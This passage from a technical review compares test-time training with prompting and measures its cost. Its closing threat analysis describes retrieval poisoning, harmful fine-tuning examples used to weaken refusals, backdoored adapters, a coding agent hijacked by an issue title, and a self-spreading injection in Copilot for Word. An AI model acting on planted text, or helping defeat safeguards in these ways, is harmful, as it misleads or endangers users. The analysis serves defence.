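To save computation, they trained on 20 neighbours instead of 50. They also describe searching a single split of the Pile, which the original system divided into 30. They tested GPT-2 on seven datasets and the larger models on at most three. They had to stop one run, GPT-Neo on code, about four fifths of the way through.

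The pattern was much the same. GPT-2's bits per byte fell to 51% of the original on code, 68% on parliamentary proceedings, 69% on Enron emails and 75% on mathematics. The gains were smaller on scientific papers (88%), Wikipedia (93%) and books (96%). GPT-2 Large went from 1.954 to 0.527 on code, close to the 0.51 that Hardt and Sun reported. GPT-Neo again did not improve on the parliamentary proceedings, where its bits per byte rose to 113% of the original.

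Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences from the original results mainly to the smaller number of neighbours. That may not be the whole explanation, because with the same reduction in neighbours, GPT-2 ended at 51% of its original score on code instead of 36%, while GPT-2 Large ended at 27% instead of 26%. The learning rate they list for GPT-2 Large is also a quarter of the one Hardt and Sun give. The ranking of the datasets is therefore better supported than the exact size of any gain.

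The experiments also included a newer model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which its developers had trained for step-by-step reasoning. On the mathematics dataset, its bits per byte fell to 78% of the original. This is the only dataset with a result for this model, because a second run ran out of memory. The developers have not disclosed the model's training data, so it is unclear whether that data included the Pile.

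Zhou and colleagues suggest that training for chat and reasoning had moved the model away from the kind of text in the dataset. If so, some of the 22% gain may come from relearning the layout of the problems, which would not help the model solve them. The reproduction also did not test the order of the neighbours or compare training with prompting.

### Better passages, and one passage repeated

Hübotter and colleagues tested whether SIFT, which avoids passages that repeat what others already cover, improves on a plain nearest-neighbour search. They used the parts of the Pile without copyright restrictions and took 50 training steps per text. Besides the two GPT-2 models, they tested Phi-3, a 2024 model with 3.8 billion weights. These are the bits per byte after training, as a percentage of the original model's:

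| Model | 50 nearest neighbours | SIFT | Nearest text, 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 78.3% | 73.5% | 133.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 80.6% | 74.9% | 153.3% |
| Phi-3 | 91.6% | 85.7% | 256.6% |

SIFT was five or six percentage points better than nearest neighbours on all three models, but a few datasets account for much of the difference. For GPT-2, it improved the result from 85% to 54% on descriptions of research grants, from 80% to 63% on patents and from 42% to 30% on code (lower is better). It made no difference on court opinions or mathematics. The Phi-3 results come from only 0.1% of the test set, or about 180 texts, so its figures for individual datasets are rough.

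With SIFT, Phi-3 reached 0.595 bits per byte, better than the 0.629 of Gemma-2, a model seven times its size. SIFT也 lowered the figure for Llama-3.2, which has 3 billion weights, from 0.640 to 0.557. The comparisons with Gemma-2 favour the small models, because each could draw on a 1.3-terabyte store during the test and Gemma-2 could not.

The last column of the table shows how much worse each model got when every step was taken on the single nearest text. Phi-3 got worse by the most, but unlike the others, it was also trained with a LoRA adapter at a higher learning rate.

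Repetition is not always harmful. On code, GPT-2 still reached 53% of its original score after 50 steps on one file. For some texts, SIFT selected the same passage for every step, which gave much better results than using 50 different neighbours. Repetition probably works when the target closely resembles the repeated passage, as with two versions of the same program.

Repeated text can cause damage even when it is true. Hübotter and colleagues suspect that this much duplication is realistic in larger or less carefully curated stores. If a store held fifty copies of an accurate page about tide gauges, a nearest-neighbour search could return all of them and leave the model worse at answering.

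### Puzzles and reasoning tasks

Akyürek and colleagues (2024) counted correct answers, so their results are a better guide to usefulness. Their main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the model gets two attempts.

A model with 1 billion weights was first fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. It solved 5% of a sample of 80 puzzles when each puzzle's examples were only in the prompt, and 29% when it was also trained on those examples. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53.0% on the full public validation set, and 61.9%, about the average human score, when combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles. Training accounts for only part of the 53.0%, because the system also solved flipped and rotated versions of each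 puzzle and took a vote among the answers.

Much of the gain depended on how the training data was built. Without the flipped, rotated and recoloured copies, the small model solved 55% fewer puzzles. When it trained on each pair separately, without the other pairs as examples, it solved 38% fewer. The copies are useful because turning a grid on its side leaves the puzzle's logic intact. There is no equally simple way to multiply the examples for an ordinary question about a software library.

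These scores are now of historical interest. In December 2024, a month after the paper appeared, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a different, held-out set of ARC puzzles. The comparison between the same model with and without training remains useful.

BIG-Bench Hard, the collection of difficult language tasks, gives a clearer comparison with prompting. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.5% with ten worked examples in the prompt, and 57.8% when it also trained on those examples, with the examples still in the prompt. The 7.3-point gain therefore came from training on examples the model could already read. Gains varied by task and reached 20 to 50 points on a few, such as completing sequences of brackets.

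Training of this kind does not have to change the weights. A model stores a set of numbers for every token it reads and uses them as it writes. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts these numbers after the model has read the worked examples, in small gradient steps, to help it predict each example's answer. Each step hides the example being predicted so that the model can't copy the answer.

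Lu and colleagues report that this beats ordinary prompting and is about as accurate as Akyürek and colleagues' method, while training much more efficiently. Combining the two methods works better still. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from optimising on the examples, whether or not the weights change. An operator could get that part of the benefit without changing the weights, although the examples would still determine what the model learns.

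### Agents that train as they work

The most recent of these experiments tests agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent during the task. Their system takes two training steps on a LoRA adapter every five actions and discards the adapter when the task ends, so the adaptation lasts for one short session.

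The experiments used three kinds of adaptation data: the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation from its environment, and the original model's summary of progress so far.

Training an agent on its own activity can reinforce a mistake. If the agent keeps opening the same empty cupboard, the system keeps training it on text about opening that cupboard, which makes it more likely to do so again. Wang and colleagues therefore give repeated text less weight in the loss. The weight of a token is

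w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

where f is the number of times that a three-token phrase containing it has appeared in earlier training text. (If several such phrases have appeared, the most frequent one counts.) A token in a new phrase has a weight of 1, and one in a phrase that has already appeared three times has a weight of 1/4.

The main test was ALFWorld, a set of 140 household tasks described in text, with a limit of 50 actions each. These are the success rates of Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model with 9 billion weights, averaged over three runs:

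| Adaptation data | Without the weighting | With the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | – |
| Own reasoning and action | 53.1% | 55.7% |
| Observation | 51.0% | 55.5% |
| Summary | 52.1% | 54.3% |

In one task, the agent had to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. Without training, it picked the bars up and put them down again until it ran out of actions. With training, its first eight actions were the same, but it then carried a bar to the can and finished the task in 14 actions.

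Wang and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. Qwen3.5-4B, which completed 1.9% of the tasks without training, never got above 6%. The 27-billion-weight version gained little on ALFWorld, where it was already stable. But on 150 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, which take many more actions, training on summaries raised its success rate from 57.8% to 62.7%, and the 9-billion-weight model's from 35.6% to 38.4%.

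They also tested whether putting the summary in the prompt would help as much as training on it, and it did not. Qwen3.5-9B completed 49.3% of the ALFWorld tasks with summaries in its prompt, compared with 54.3% when it trained on them. With neither, it completed 51.4% according to the appendix that describes this test, or 50.7% according to the main results. On either figure, training on the summaries improved the result, while putting them in the prompt lowered it slightly, by two or three tasks out of 140.

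The summary's position may explain part of this. The system added it to the instructions at the start of the prompt, and in tasks of more than 30 actions, newer observations crowded it out. A summary placed beside the latest observation might have worked better. Wang and colleagues say the result does not rule out good uses of summaries in prompts.

### Training on a text or reading it

An operator who has found a relevant text can put it in the prompt instead of training on it, so the most useful comparison is between these two methods. In Hardt and Sun's experiment, training on neighbours improved GPT-2 Large's overall score from 1.07 to 0.85 (lower is better), while putting them in the prompt improved it only to 1.06.

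That was a weak test of prompting. GPT-2 Large can process only about a thousand tokens at once, so the prompt had room for the text itself and only a small part of the 50 neighbours, while training could use all of them in full. GPT-2 had also not been specifically trained to use retrieved text.

Hübotter and colleagues put passages chosen by SIFT in GPT-2 Large's prompt, separated by paragraph breaks, and its bits per byte fell to 89.4% of the original, compared with about 99% for the same model in Hardt and Sun's experiment. Training on the SIFT passages still did better than putting them in the prompt, lowering bits per byte to 74.9% of the original.

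For Phi-3, the difference between prompting and training nearly disappeared. Prompting lowered the score to 87.1% of the original and training lowered it to 85.7%, with standard errors of about two points on each. The gap closed mainly because training did less for the stronger model, with a gain of 14% compared with 25% for GPT-2 Large. Phi-3 had room for a longer prompt (about 4,000 tokens), but prompting helped it only slightly more than it had helped GPT-2 Large.

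Which method worked better also depended on the subject. For code and mathematics, training Phi-3 was much better than prompting it (46.5% against 71.3% for code, and 75.3% against 100.8% for mathematics, where prompting gave no benefit). Prompting was a few points better for web pages, Wikipedia and medical abstracts. Hübotter and colleagues associate code and mathematics with reasoning, but another possible explanation is that both contain rigid patterns, which a model can learn from many examples without remembering any one of them.

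For remembering particular facts, however, the prompt worked better in the earlier experiment with a hundred facts. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found a similar gap with questions about long documents. They trained the adapters on the documents in advance instead of for each request. One of their tests was QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%.

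| What the model had | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither document nor adapter | 26.1% | 32.0% |
| One adapter | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| Full document in the prompt | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Full document and one adapter | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Full document and three merged adapters | 76.3% | 69.2% |

The adapter clearly stored some information from the document, but both models scored almost 30 points higher when given the full text. Using the single adapter along with the full text lowered accuracy by five or six points. For the last row, Back and colleagues trained separate adapters on different parts of a document and merged the three that best matched the question. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by one point.

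The form of the training text also made a large difference. Back and colleagues tested adapters on questions about recent research papers and had another model grade the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's average grade was 3.2 when they trained the adapter on the raw text and 5.9 when they trained it on questions and answers that a stronger model had written from that text. A system like Hardt and Sun's trains on raw text, the weakest form in this test, so it might be worse at learning facts than we would expect from its bits per byte.

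These results strengthen the earlier case for using the prompt when someone needs a particular fact. The case for training is stronger when a request depends on a pattern that runs through many examples, or when an agent loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the strongest current models, because the largest model in these direct comparisons between training and prompting has 9 billion weights. A more informative test would give a much larger model well-chosen passages in a long prompt and compare its accuracy with and without also training it on those passages. Akyürek and colleagues made this comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, but with an 8-billion-weight model and ten short examples instead of retrieved documents.

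## Measurements of time, memory and serving cost

An operator has to decide whether any improvement from training justifies the extra computing. The system has to find suitable text, train on it and keep the changed weights in memory until the answer is finished. Requests are also harder to process together when they don't share one model.

### Finding the text

In Hardt and Sun's system, the embeddings of 210 million texts take up 810 gigabytes, and adding the texts brings the total to 2.1 terabytes. They split this data across 180 servers. Each server finds the nearest texts in its own part, and the machine that sent the query picks the nearest of those. Over 1,000 test queries, a search took 1.35 seconds on average. The servers had no GPUs, and Hardt and Sun expected that adding them would speed up the search. They chose 180 servers as a reasonable compromise, since using more would have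 reduced the work for each one but increased network traffic.

A system that puts retrieved text in the prompt needs the same search, so search time isn't a reason to prefer either method. Hübotter and colleagues found that choosing passages from 1,000 candidates with SIFT, which avoids repetition, took less than 5% longer than a plain nearest-neighbour search. That would add less than 0.07 seconds to a search of 1.35 seconds. The overhead stays this small only while the table of similarities between candidates fits in the GPU's memory.

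### Training compared with reading

By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes about 2 operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because working backwards through the network adds 2 operations per weight to pass the error from layer to layer and 2 to calculate the gradient. Training a LoRA adapter takes about 4, because the system doesn't need gradients for the original weights.

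Attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones, adds about 4 × d operations per layer for each pair of tokens, where d is the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent a token).

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the search returns twenty passages of 1,000 tokens each. Reading them in one prompt involves about 200 million pairs of tokens, because every token can draw on all the passages before it. Training on the passages one at a time involves only 10 million. In trillions of operations, the costs are:

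| Method | Weights | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all twenty in one prompt | 320 | 105 | 425 |
| Training an adapter | 640 | 16 | 656 |
| Training every weight | 960 | 16 | 976 |

Training an adapter takes about 1.5 times as many operations as reading, and training every weight takes 2.3 times as many. On hardware that sustained 200 trillion operations a second, reading would take about 2 seconds, training an adapter about 3, and training every weight about 5.

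Hardt and Sun preferred training to reading passages in the prompt partly because attention takes more computation as prompts get longer. In this example, training an adapter takes fewer operations than reading only above about 64 passages, and training every weight does so only above about 125. With fifty passages, reading would still take the fewest operations.

The estimate leaves out several things:

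- **Memory for training.** The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. At two bytes per number, the 8 billion weights take 16 gigabytes, and their gradients and averages add another 48. An adapter avoids nearly all of this addition, but both methods also need room for intermediate results.
- **Waiting.** Each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the twenty steps have to run in sequence. A short passage may also leave much of a large GPU idle.
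- **Writing the answer.** A model that has read the passages must keep using what it stored about all 20,000 tokens for every token it writes. An adapted model without the passages in its prompt avoids this.
- **Reuse.** If many people ask about the same passages, the system can read them once and save the result.

Real texts also vary much more in length than these passages. Hardt and Sun found that the training time per neighbour differed greatly between datasets, because some contain very short texts and others contain whole books.

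Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, estimate the computation needed to train a model on a long text that is also in its prompt. A single training step over the whole text, changing all the weights, takes as many operations as generating about 1.2 tokens for each token in the text. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that's about 120,000 generated tokens.

They don't derive the 1.2, but it is consistent with their compute formulas. If attention accounts for most of the compute, generating x times as many tokens as the text contains takes x + x²/2 times as much compute as reading the text. A training step that takes twice as much compute as reading therefore matches generation at x = 1.24. By the rule of thumb above, a step takes three times as much compute as reading and x is about 1.65, so the published estimate may be low.

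This comparison is based on the number of operations, not time. The training step would take much less time than generating 120,000 tokens, because a model generates tokens one after another but can process a whole text in parallel during training.

### Storing the changed weights

The size of the change determines how many adapted models fit on one GPU. A full copy of a 4-billion-weight model takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used adapters with 21.2 million weights for Qwen3-4B, a model of this size. Each adapter takes up 40.5 mebibytes (about 42 megabytes), less than a hundredth of the full copy.

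Reading also takes memory, because the model stores numbers for each token it reads, called the key-value cache. For Qwen3-4B, the cache takes up 144 kibibytes per token, so one of these adapters is as large as the cache for 288 tokens. For shorter texts, the adapter takes more memory than the cache. The twenty passages in the example would need a cache of about 2,800 MiB, 69 times the size of the adapter.

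Reset adaptation needs this space only until the model finishes its answer. An operator who keeps an adapter for every document needs about 40 gibibytes (GiB, 1,024 MiB each) per thousand documents, but can store the adapters in cheaper memory until they are requested. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.9 milliseconds to load an adapter from the server's main memory, compared with 6.1 milliseconds for the cache of a 2,048-token text.

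A smaller adapter takes up less space but holds less information. Back and colleagues trained adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 (the rank is the narrow dimension r of the adapter's matrices) on lists of invented phone numbers and false facts containing 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. At every rank, accuracy fell as the lists grew, and it fell sooner at low ranks. Low-rank adapters nevertheless stored the most text per weight, so several small adapters can hold more text than a single large adapter of the same total size, but the system then has to choose the right one for each question. In a test on research papers, choosing by embedding similarity led to so many mistakes that a single adapter trained on all the papers could do better.

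### Serving requests that use different weights

When a model generates an answer, the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Serving software therefore processes requests in batches, fetching the weights once and using them for every request in the batch. This doesn't work if each request has its own full set of weights.

*RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) measured throughput for a 4-billion-weight model that changes some of its weights every 128 tokens as it writes. These are the "fast weights" of the related technique described earlier. With eight requests waiting, a system that handled them one at a time produced a total of 29.5 tokens a second, while three separate copies of the model on the same GPU produced 79.8.

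The paper's system, RW-TTT, uses one set of shared weights for all requests and a separate set of fast weights for each. It labels each step by request and by whether it only uses the fast weights or also changes them. It then batches steps of the same kind and saves each change only for its own request. This raised total throughput to 274.6 tokens a second, 9.3 times that of handling requests one at a time and 3.4 times that of the three copies.

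The batching didn't make the answers worse. On RULER, a set of tests with long prompts, the model scored 76.4 with RW-TTT and 76.3 without it at 32,000 tokens, and 67.7 either way at 64,000.

The main speed test included only 32 weight changes across 4,096 generated tokens. In a stress test with many more changes, total throughput fell to 174.7 tokens a second, still almost six times the speed of handling requests separately. Memory was a firmer limit. With 16,000-token prompts, seven requests used 65.6 GiB and an eighth didn't fit on the GPU.

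Yang and colleagues compared RW-TTT only with other ways of serving a model whose weights change. They didn't measure a model with fixed weights on the same requests, so it's unclear how much of the lost efficiency RW-TTT recovers. Their speed measurements also exclude the time spent processing the prompts.

Requests are easier to batch when a system finishes training each adapter before it starts to answer, because the adapter then stays fixed while the model writes. The serving systems S-LoRA and Punica can already batch requests that use different fixed adapters. Zhong and colleagues used the same technique for 32 requests, each with its own adapter, and generated about 8,300 tokens a second. When each request had a 2,048-token text in its prompt instead of an adapter, the rate was 5,200. The remaining difficulty with adapters is mostly in batching the training steps, which these figures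 don't include. A system that changes every weight, as Hardt and Sun's does, can't use this technique.

*Latent Context Compilation* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) avoids serving request-specific weights. It trains an adapter to compress a text into a cache one sixteenth as long, then discards the adapter. The original model can use the compressed cache like any other prompt, so ordinary batching still works. But the standard setup makes 45 passes over 4,000 training samples to compress a text, which is worthwhile only if people will ask about that text many times.

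### Stopping early

Taking fifty training steps for every request wastes compute on requests that need few or none. Hübotter and colleagues give the example of someone typing "Hello" to a chatbot. They propose a stopping rule based on σₙ, SIFT's estimate of the uncertainty remaining after n steps. This estimate starts at 1.

The rule treats 1/σₙ as an estimate of how much training has improved the model's predictions. Training stops before step n if

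σₙ > 1/(αn)

where α sets how much improvement the operator requires per step. With α at 0.1, the uncertainty must be no higher than 0.5 for step 20 to go ahead, and no higher than 0.2 for step 50. If the store contains nothing relevant and σₙ stays close to 1, training ends after ten steps. The rule can't stop it sooner, because σₙ never exceeds 1. With a setting this low, the system would therefore still take ten steps for "Hello". A higher α would save those steps but would also cut training short for requests that benefit from it.

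In tests with GPT-2, Hübotter and colleagues found that the improvement under this stopping rule was proportional to the compute used. The rule is much less reliable for any single request, and will sometimes stop too soon or too late, because σₙ is only loosely related to the trained model's prediction error.

A simpler option is to take fewer steps for every request. Stopping after 20 neighbours instead of 50 took less than half the computing and kept most of the improvement in Hardt and Sun's tests. More of the improvement may be lost on code, where GPT-2 improved less in Zhou and colleagues' reproduction with 20 neighbours.

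### Training only the query weights

Bansal and colleagues reduce the computation needed to train on a long prompt by changing only the attention weights that produce queries. For each token, a model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much each of their values should count. The cache holds the keys and values, so it stays valid when only the query weights change. If training changed the weights that produce keys or values, the model would have to read the whole text again to rebuild the cache.

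The paper's method, query-only test-time training, reads the text once and then takes 32 training steps, each on a random stretch of 128 tokens. Together, these steps take about as many operations as generating 8,192 tokens (2 × 32 × 128). For a text of 100,000 tokens, that's about a fifteenth of the paper's estimate for one full training step.

They compared this with spending the same number of operations on step-by-step reasoning before the answer. These are the average scores of Qwen3-8B on two collections of tasks with long texts:

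| Test | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Query training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| ZeroScrolls | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

Query training lowered the model's scores on two sets of meeting and television summaries in ZeroScrolls, from 9.8 to 8.6 and from 10.4 to 7.9. Reasoning worked better than query training on short texts. When Qwen3-4B had to find an error in a 512-token bank log, it succeeded 36% of the time with reasoning and 28% with query training. With logs of about 2,500 tokens, query training did better, succeeding 14% of the time compared with 6% for reasoning.

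The comparison may favour query training slightly, because Bansal and colleagues chose the best of six learning rates for each dataset. They didn't compare query training with training all the weights, which they considered impractical for texts this long, so the quality lost by training only the queries is unknown.

The reported timings are also hard to rely on. For Qwen3-8B, query training is reported to add exactly 20.48 seconds at 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, even though the paper's own formula has the cost growing with the length of the text. Every margin of error is 4% of the value it accompanies. The operation count is better supported than the timings.

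### Producing an adapter without training

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another network. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained one to turn a document into a LoRA adapter in a single pass, so the system can change the model for a request without taking any training steps. *SHINE* (2026) describes another hypernetwork, and Zhong and colleagues built a third, CLIK.

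CLIK, a network trained in advance, reads a passage and produces an adapter. The model then answers questions about the passage using only that adapter. Training adjusts CLIK until the model's next-token probabilities are close to those it would give with the passage in its prompt. This took 39,100 GPU-hours for Qwen3-4B, which is worthwhile only if the operator then uses CLIK for a very large number of documents.

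Zhong and colleagues compared the three networks on 2,048-token texts. They also tested CLIK-B, a smaller version that produces only the part of the adapter that varies most between documents, and SnapKV, which keeps the text's cache but shrinks it to 256 tokens. The score, out of 100, measures how well the words of an answer match the correct ones, averaged over six sets of questions. Speed is the total for 32 requests about different texts.

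| Method | Preparation (milliseconds) | Storage per text (MiB) | Speed (tokens per second) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, with its cache saved | 182 | 288 | 5,200 | 50.4 |
| SnapKV | 183 | 36 | 9,000 | 39.4 |
| CLIK | 427 | 40.5 | 8,300 | 30.0 |
| CLIK-B | 204 | 2.8 | 8,900 | 26.4 |
| SHINE | 259 | 40.5 | 8,300 | 21.2 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 282 | 40.5 | 8,300 | 13.6 |

All three networks produce an adapter in less than half a second, but the loss of quality is large. CLIK scored 20 points below the model given the full text, and Doc-to-LoRA scored below the original model with no text, which averaged 16.8. Adapters also don't make later questions noticeably faster to answer. Once the system has prepared the text, the first token of an answer takes 3.5 milliseconds with a CLIK adapter and 3.7 with the saved cache.

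An adapter's main advantages are in storage and in speed with many requests. SnapKV offers similar advantages with a smaller loss, but it has to select again what to keep for each new question, which takes about as long as reading the text. An adapter is therefore more attractive when people ask many questions about one document and memory is limited.

These scores probably understate how much Doc-to-LoRA's adapters store. Zhong and colleagues retrained both rival networks on their own data, and Doc-to-LoRA tended to produce long answers where short ones were expected. On one set of questions, its answers contained 79% of the correct words, but only 20% of the words in them were correct. In the original Doc-to-LoRA paper, Charakorn and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy at recalling a fact hidden in a text more than four times as long as the model could normally read.

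Another test depended less on answer length. Zhong and colleagues put an invented name or date, which the model couldn't already know, in a passage and asked the model for it. The model answered correctly 94% of the time with the passage in its prompt, 73% with a CLIK adapter, 53% with SHINE and 43% with Doc-to-LoRA. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, the model followed the passage 56% of the time with CLIK's adapter and 85% with the passage in its prompt. This is a drawback for an operator who wants to correct outdated knowledge, but it also means that a false passage changes fewer answers through the adapter than through the prompt.

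Current models are much larger than Qwen3-4B. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens without the document in its prompt, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. As a next step, *Internalizer* proposes measuring whether this makes answers on real tasks more accurate.

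A search usually returns several documents, and the hypernetwork would produce a separate adapter for each. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes merging the documents' intermediate representations before the hypernetwork turns them into adapter weights.

### Use outside research

Widely used serving software isn't designed for weights that change with each request. Yang and colleagues explain that vLLM and SGLang keep a separate cache for each request but share one fixed set of weights across requests. S-LoRA and Punica accept different adapters but don't update them while the model is answering. An operator could still train an adapter separately and load it into one of these systems before the model answers.

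RW-TTT fills part of this gap, but it is a prototype. Yang and colleagues tested it on up to eight GPUs in one machine, but not with models split across several GPUs, as the largest models usually are. *Internalizer* likewise presents its network as a basis for further work.

The measurements in these papers come from research systems, so they don't show whether any public service already changes a model's weights for each request or session. A company could do so without its users noticing, because the adapted model would answer through the same interface. A customer could also imitate the method with a general fine-tuning service by uploading the retrieved text as training data, querying the resulting model and then deleting it. The customer wouldn't have to build a serving system, but would have to wait for a separate training job before every answer.

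## Threat analysis: how untrusted text reaches the weights

An operator who takes adaptation data from the open web, a shared store or users' files lets other people influence the model's weights. Research on the risks often groups three cases together: an outsider plants text that the system later retrieves, a user supplies harmful training text, or training weakens the model's safeguards without any attack. The cases differ in who is harmed and in what access an attacker, if there is one, needs.

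### Outsiders, users and accidents

Text planted by an outsider can harm a user who has done nothing wrong. Suppose someone edits the wiki page on the tide-gauge library so that it recommends "skip_bad". Weeks later, the system retrieves the page for a programmer, who gets a wrong answer and may lose data by following it. The outsider must be able to write to a source that the system searches, and must get the page to rank highly for a question whose wording they don't control.

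An attacker may need very little access to plant text. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies systems that put retrieved text in the prompt of a model with fixed weights. Its method prepares a single document without querying the target system or knowing the model's weights or which embedding model the system uses for search. The document presents a false claim as an update to existing knowledge and gives no direct command. A file that a user uploads in good faith can also contain planted text if someone else wrote it.

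A harmful user supplies the training text and also asks the question, usually to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. The victims are the people the user harms with that answer. Antonelli and colleagues examine an operator that lets users provide training examples. Their simulated attacker pairs harmful requests with the first words of a cooperative reply, so the training data contains no complete harmful answer. Feng and colleagues assume even less access. Their user only sends chat messages, and the service trains on each one automatically.

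Antonelli and colleagues put retrieved text in the same category as examples from the user. But in their experiments one person controls both the training text and the question, so the results don't measure how often an outsider could mislead an innocent user. An outsider has to anticipate the question, and their text has to compete with the other texts that the search returns.

Even without an attacker, training may weaken refusals as a side effect. Antonelli and colleagues also trained models only on the request each was about to answer. Several smaller models then fulfilled more harmful requests, while the two largest changed little. The paper calls these prompts clean because they contained no added text designed to defeat the safeguards. They were still harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that training on a harmless request makes a model less safe.

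Ordinary fine-tuning provides better evidence that harmless text can have this effect. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless samples alone can compromise the safety training of models trained to follow instructions. They call this safety alignment drift, a term that also covers models that start refusing harmless requests. They distinguish it from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. With drift, the operator has no attacker to block, and the person who receives a bad answer may have no reason to suspect it.

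### Where each party can act

Li and colleagues sort attackers by their access. Some can add training data, some can change the weights directly, some publish adapters for others to download, and some can only use a company's fine-tuning interface. Their survey leaves out attacks that work purely through retrieved text, because those don't change any weights. That distinction no longer holds under per-request adaptation, where the model trains on the text it retrieves, so anyone who can add a page to the retrieval store can also add training data.

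| Point in the loop | An outsider | The user | With no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Adds or edits a page | Uploads a file | The store contains errors |
| Ranking | Makes a page resemble likely questions | Words the request that drives the search | The search returns texts on the wrong subject |
| Training objective | Can act only through the text | May supply examples with answers | Training weakens refusals |
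| Stored adapter | Alters a source document or publishes an adapter | Adds text to an adapter that others share | The system loads the wrong adapter |
| Later requests | Affects them if the change persists | Builds up a change over a session | Small changes accumulate |

Training on many neighbours makes the ranking easier to exploit. A planted page in thirtieth place would be left out of a prompt built from the five best passages, but a system that trains on fifty neighbours would take a training step on it. An attacker may also get pages to the top of the ranking. *TRIS* (2026) illustrates an attack in which someone writes a few documents designed to rank highly for one chosen question.

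The training objective can favour planted text even though an outsider cannot control the objective. The service that Feng and colleagues tested gives more weight to messages that the model predicts poorly. It skips a message if the average loss per token, s, is no higher than a threshold τ. Otherwise, it multiplies the loss by 0.1 × e^(s − τ). A message with an average loss of 4 therefore gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 3, although the optimiser's rescaling may reduce the difference. The rule concentrates training on unfamiliar material, which may include false or manipulative text.

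An attacker can plant text in a document before the operator converts it into a stored adapter, or publish a malicious adapter for operators to download. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, which people often use after only a quick check. It also shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter.

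Merging makes a bad document harder to remove. *Latent Merger* produces one adapter for a whole set of documents, so an operator who discovers a planted page can't unload that page's contribution separately and would have to rebuild the adapter without the page.

### Resets, shared adapters and leaks between users

If the system restores the original weights after each answer, a planted page can affect only the answers for which the system retrieves it. One answer may be enough to do harm, especially when the model can take actions, because restoring the weights doesn't undo them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which a coding agent read the maliciously worded title of a GitHub issue and ran the attacker's code.

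A reset also leaves the page in the store, where the system can retrieve it for the next similar question. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) describes a related problem that Håkon Måløy found in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the document it was drafting and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then affect others in the same way, without any change to the model's weights. If an operator saves answers in the store that supplies adaptation data, planted text might spread similarly despite the resets.

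Persistent adaptation extends the harm to people whose questions never retrieve the planted page. A bad update fades if the system regularly pulls the weights back towards their original values, as some forms of dynamic evaluation do after every step. If the system pulled them 1% of the way back after every request, about 37% of the update would remain after 100 requests, and less than 1% after 500. Without such a pull, the change could last until later training overwrote it or the operator noticed it.

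Feng and colleagues studied a limited form of persistence, in which the service keeps an adapter for one conversation and then discards it. A user can build up a change to the adapter over several messages but can't pass it on to anyone else. The effect was largely specific to the request the session had been leading up to. If all users shared such an adapter, those asking about the attacker's subject would probably be most at risk.

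Even an adapter made from harmless text could make answers worse if it is loaded for the wrong person. Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and tested it on unrelated reading questions. The model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt instead. They suggest that Doc-to-LoRA, their adapter-generating network, had learned to generate adapters for questions about the document, because all its training questions were.

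It could also reveal that person's text. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that users might convert long private documents into adapters to save memory. Their recall test showed that a model can then repeat a fact from a document that isn't in its prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) uses the same network to recover the content of documents by questioning a model that has the adapter but not the text. Rewording the questions rarely changed the content of the replies.

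If an operator made an adapter from one customer's contract and loaded it for another customer, the second customer could presumably learn the contract's terms by asking about them. This is an inference from the recall results, since neither paper tests leakage between users. Discarding each adapter after one answer would remove most of the risk, but the system would still have to keep simultaneous requests separate.

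### Reading an instruction and training on one

Planted text can contain a claim or a command. A false claim does harm when the model repeats it, and training on the claim makes that more likely. A command, such as a line in the wiki page telling AI systems to recommend a certain download, does harm only if the model acts on it.

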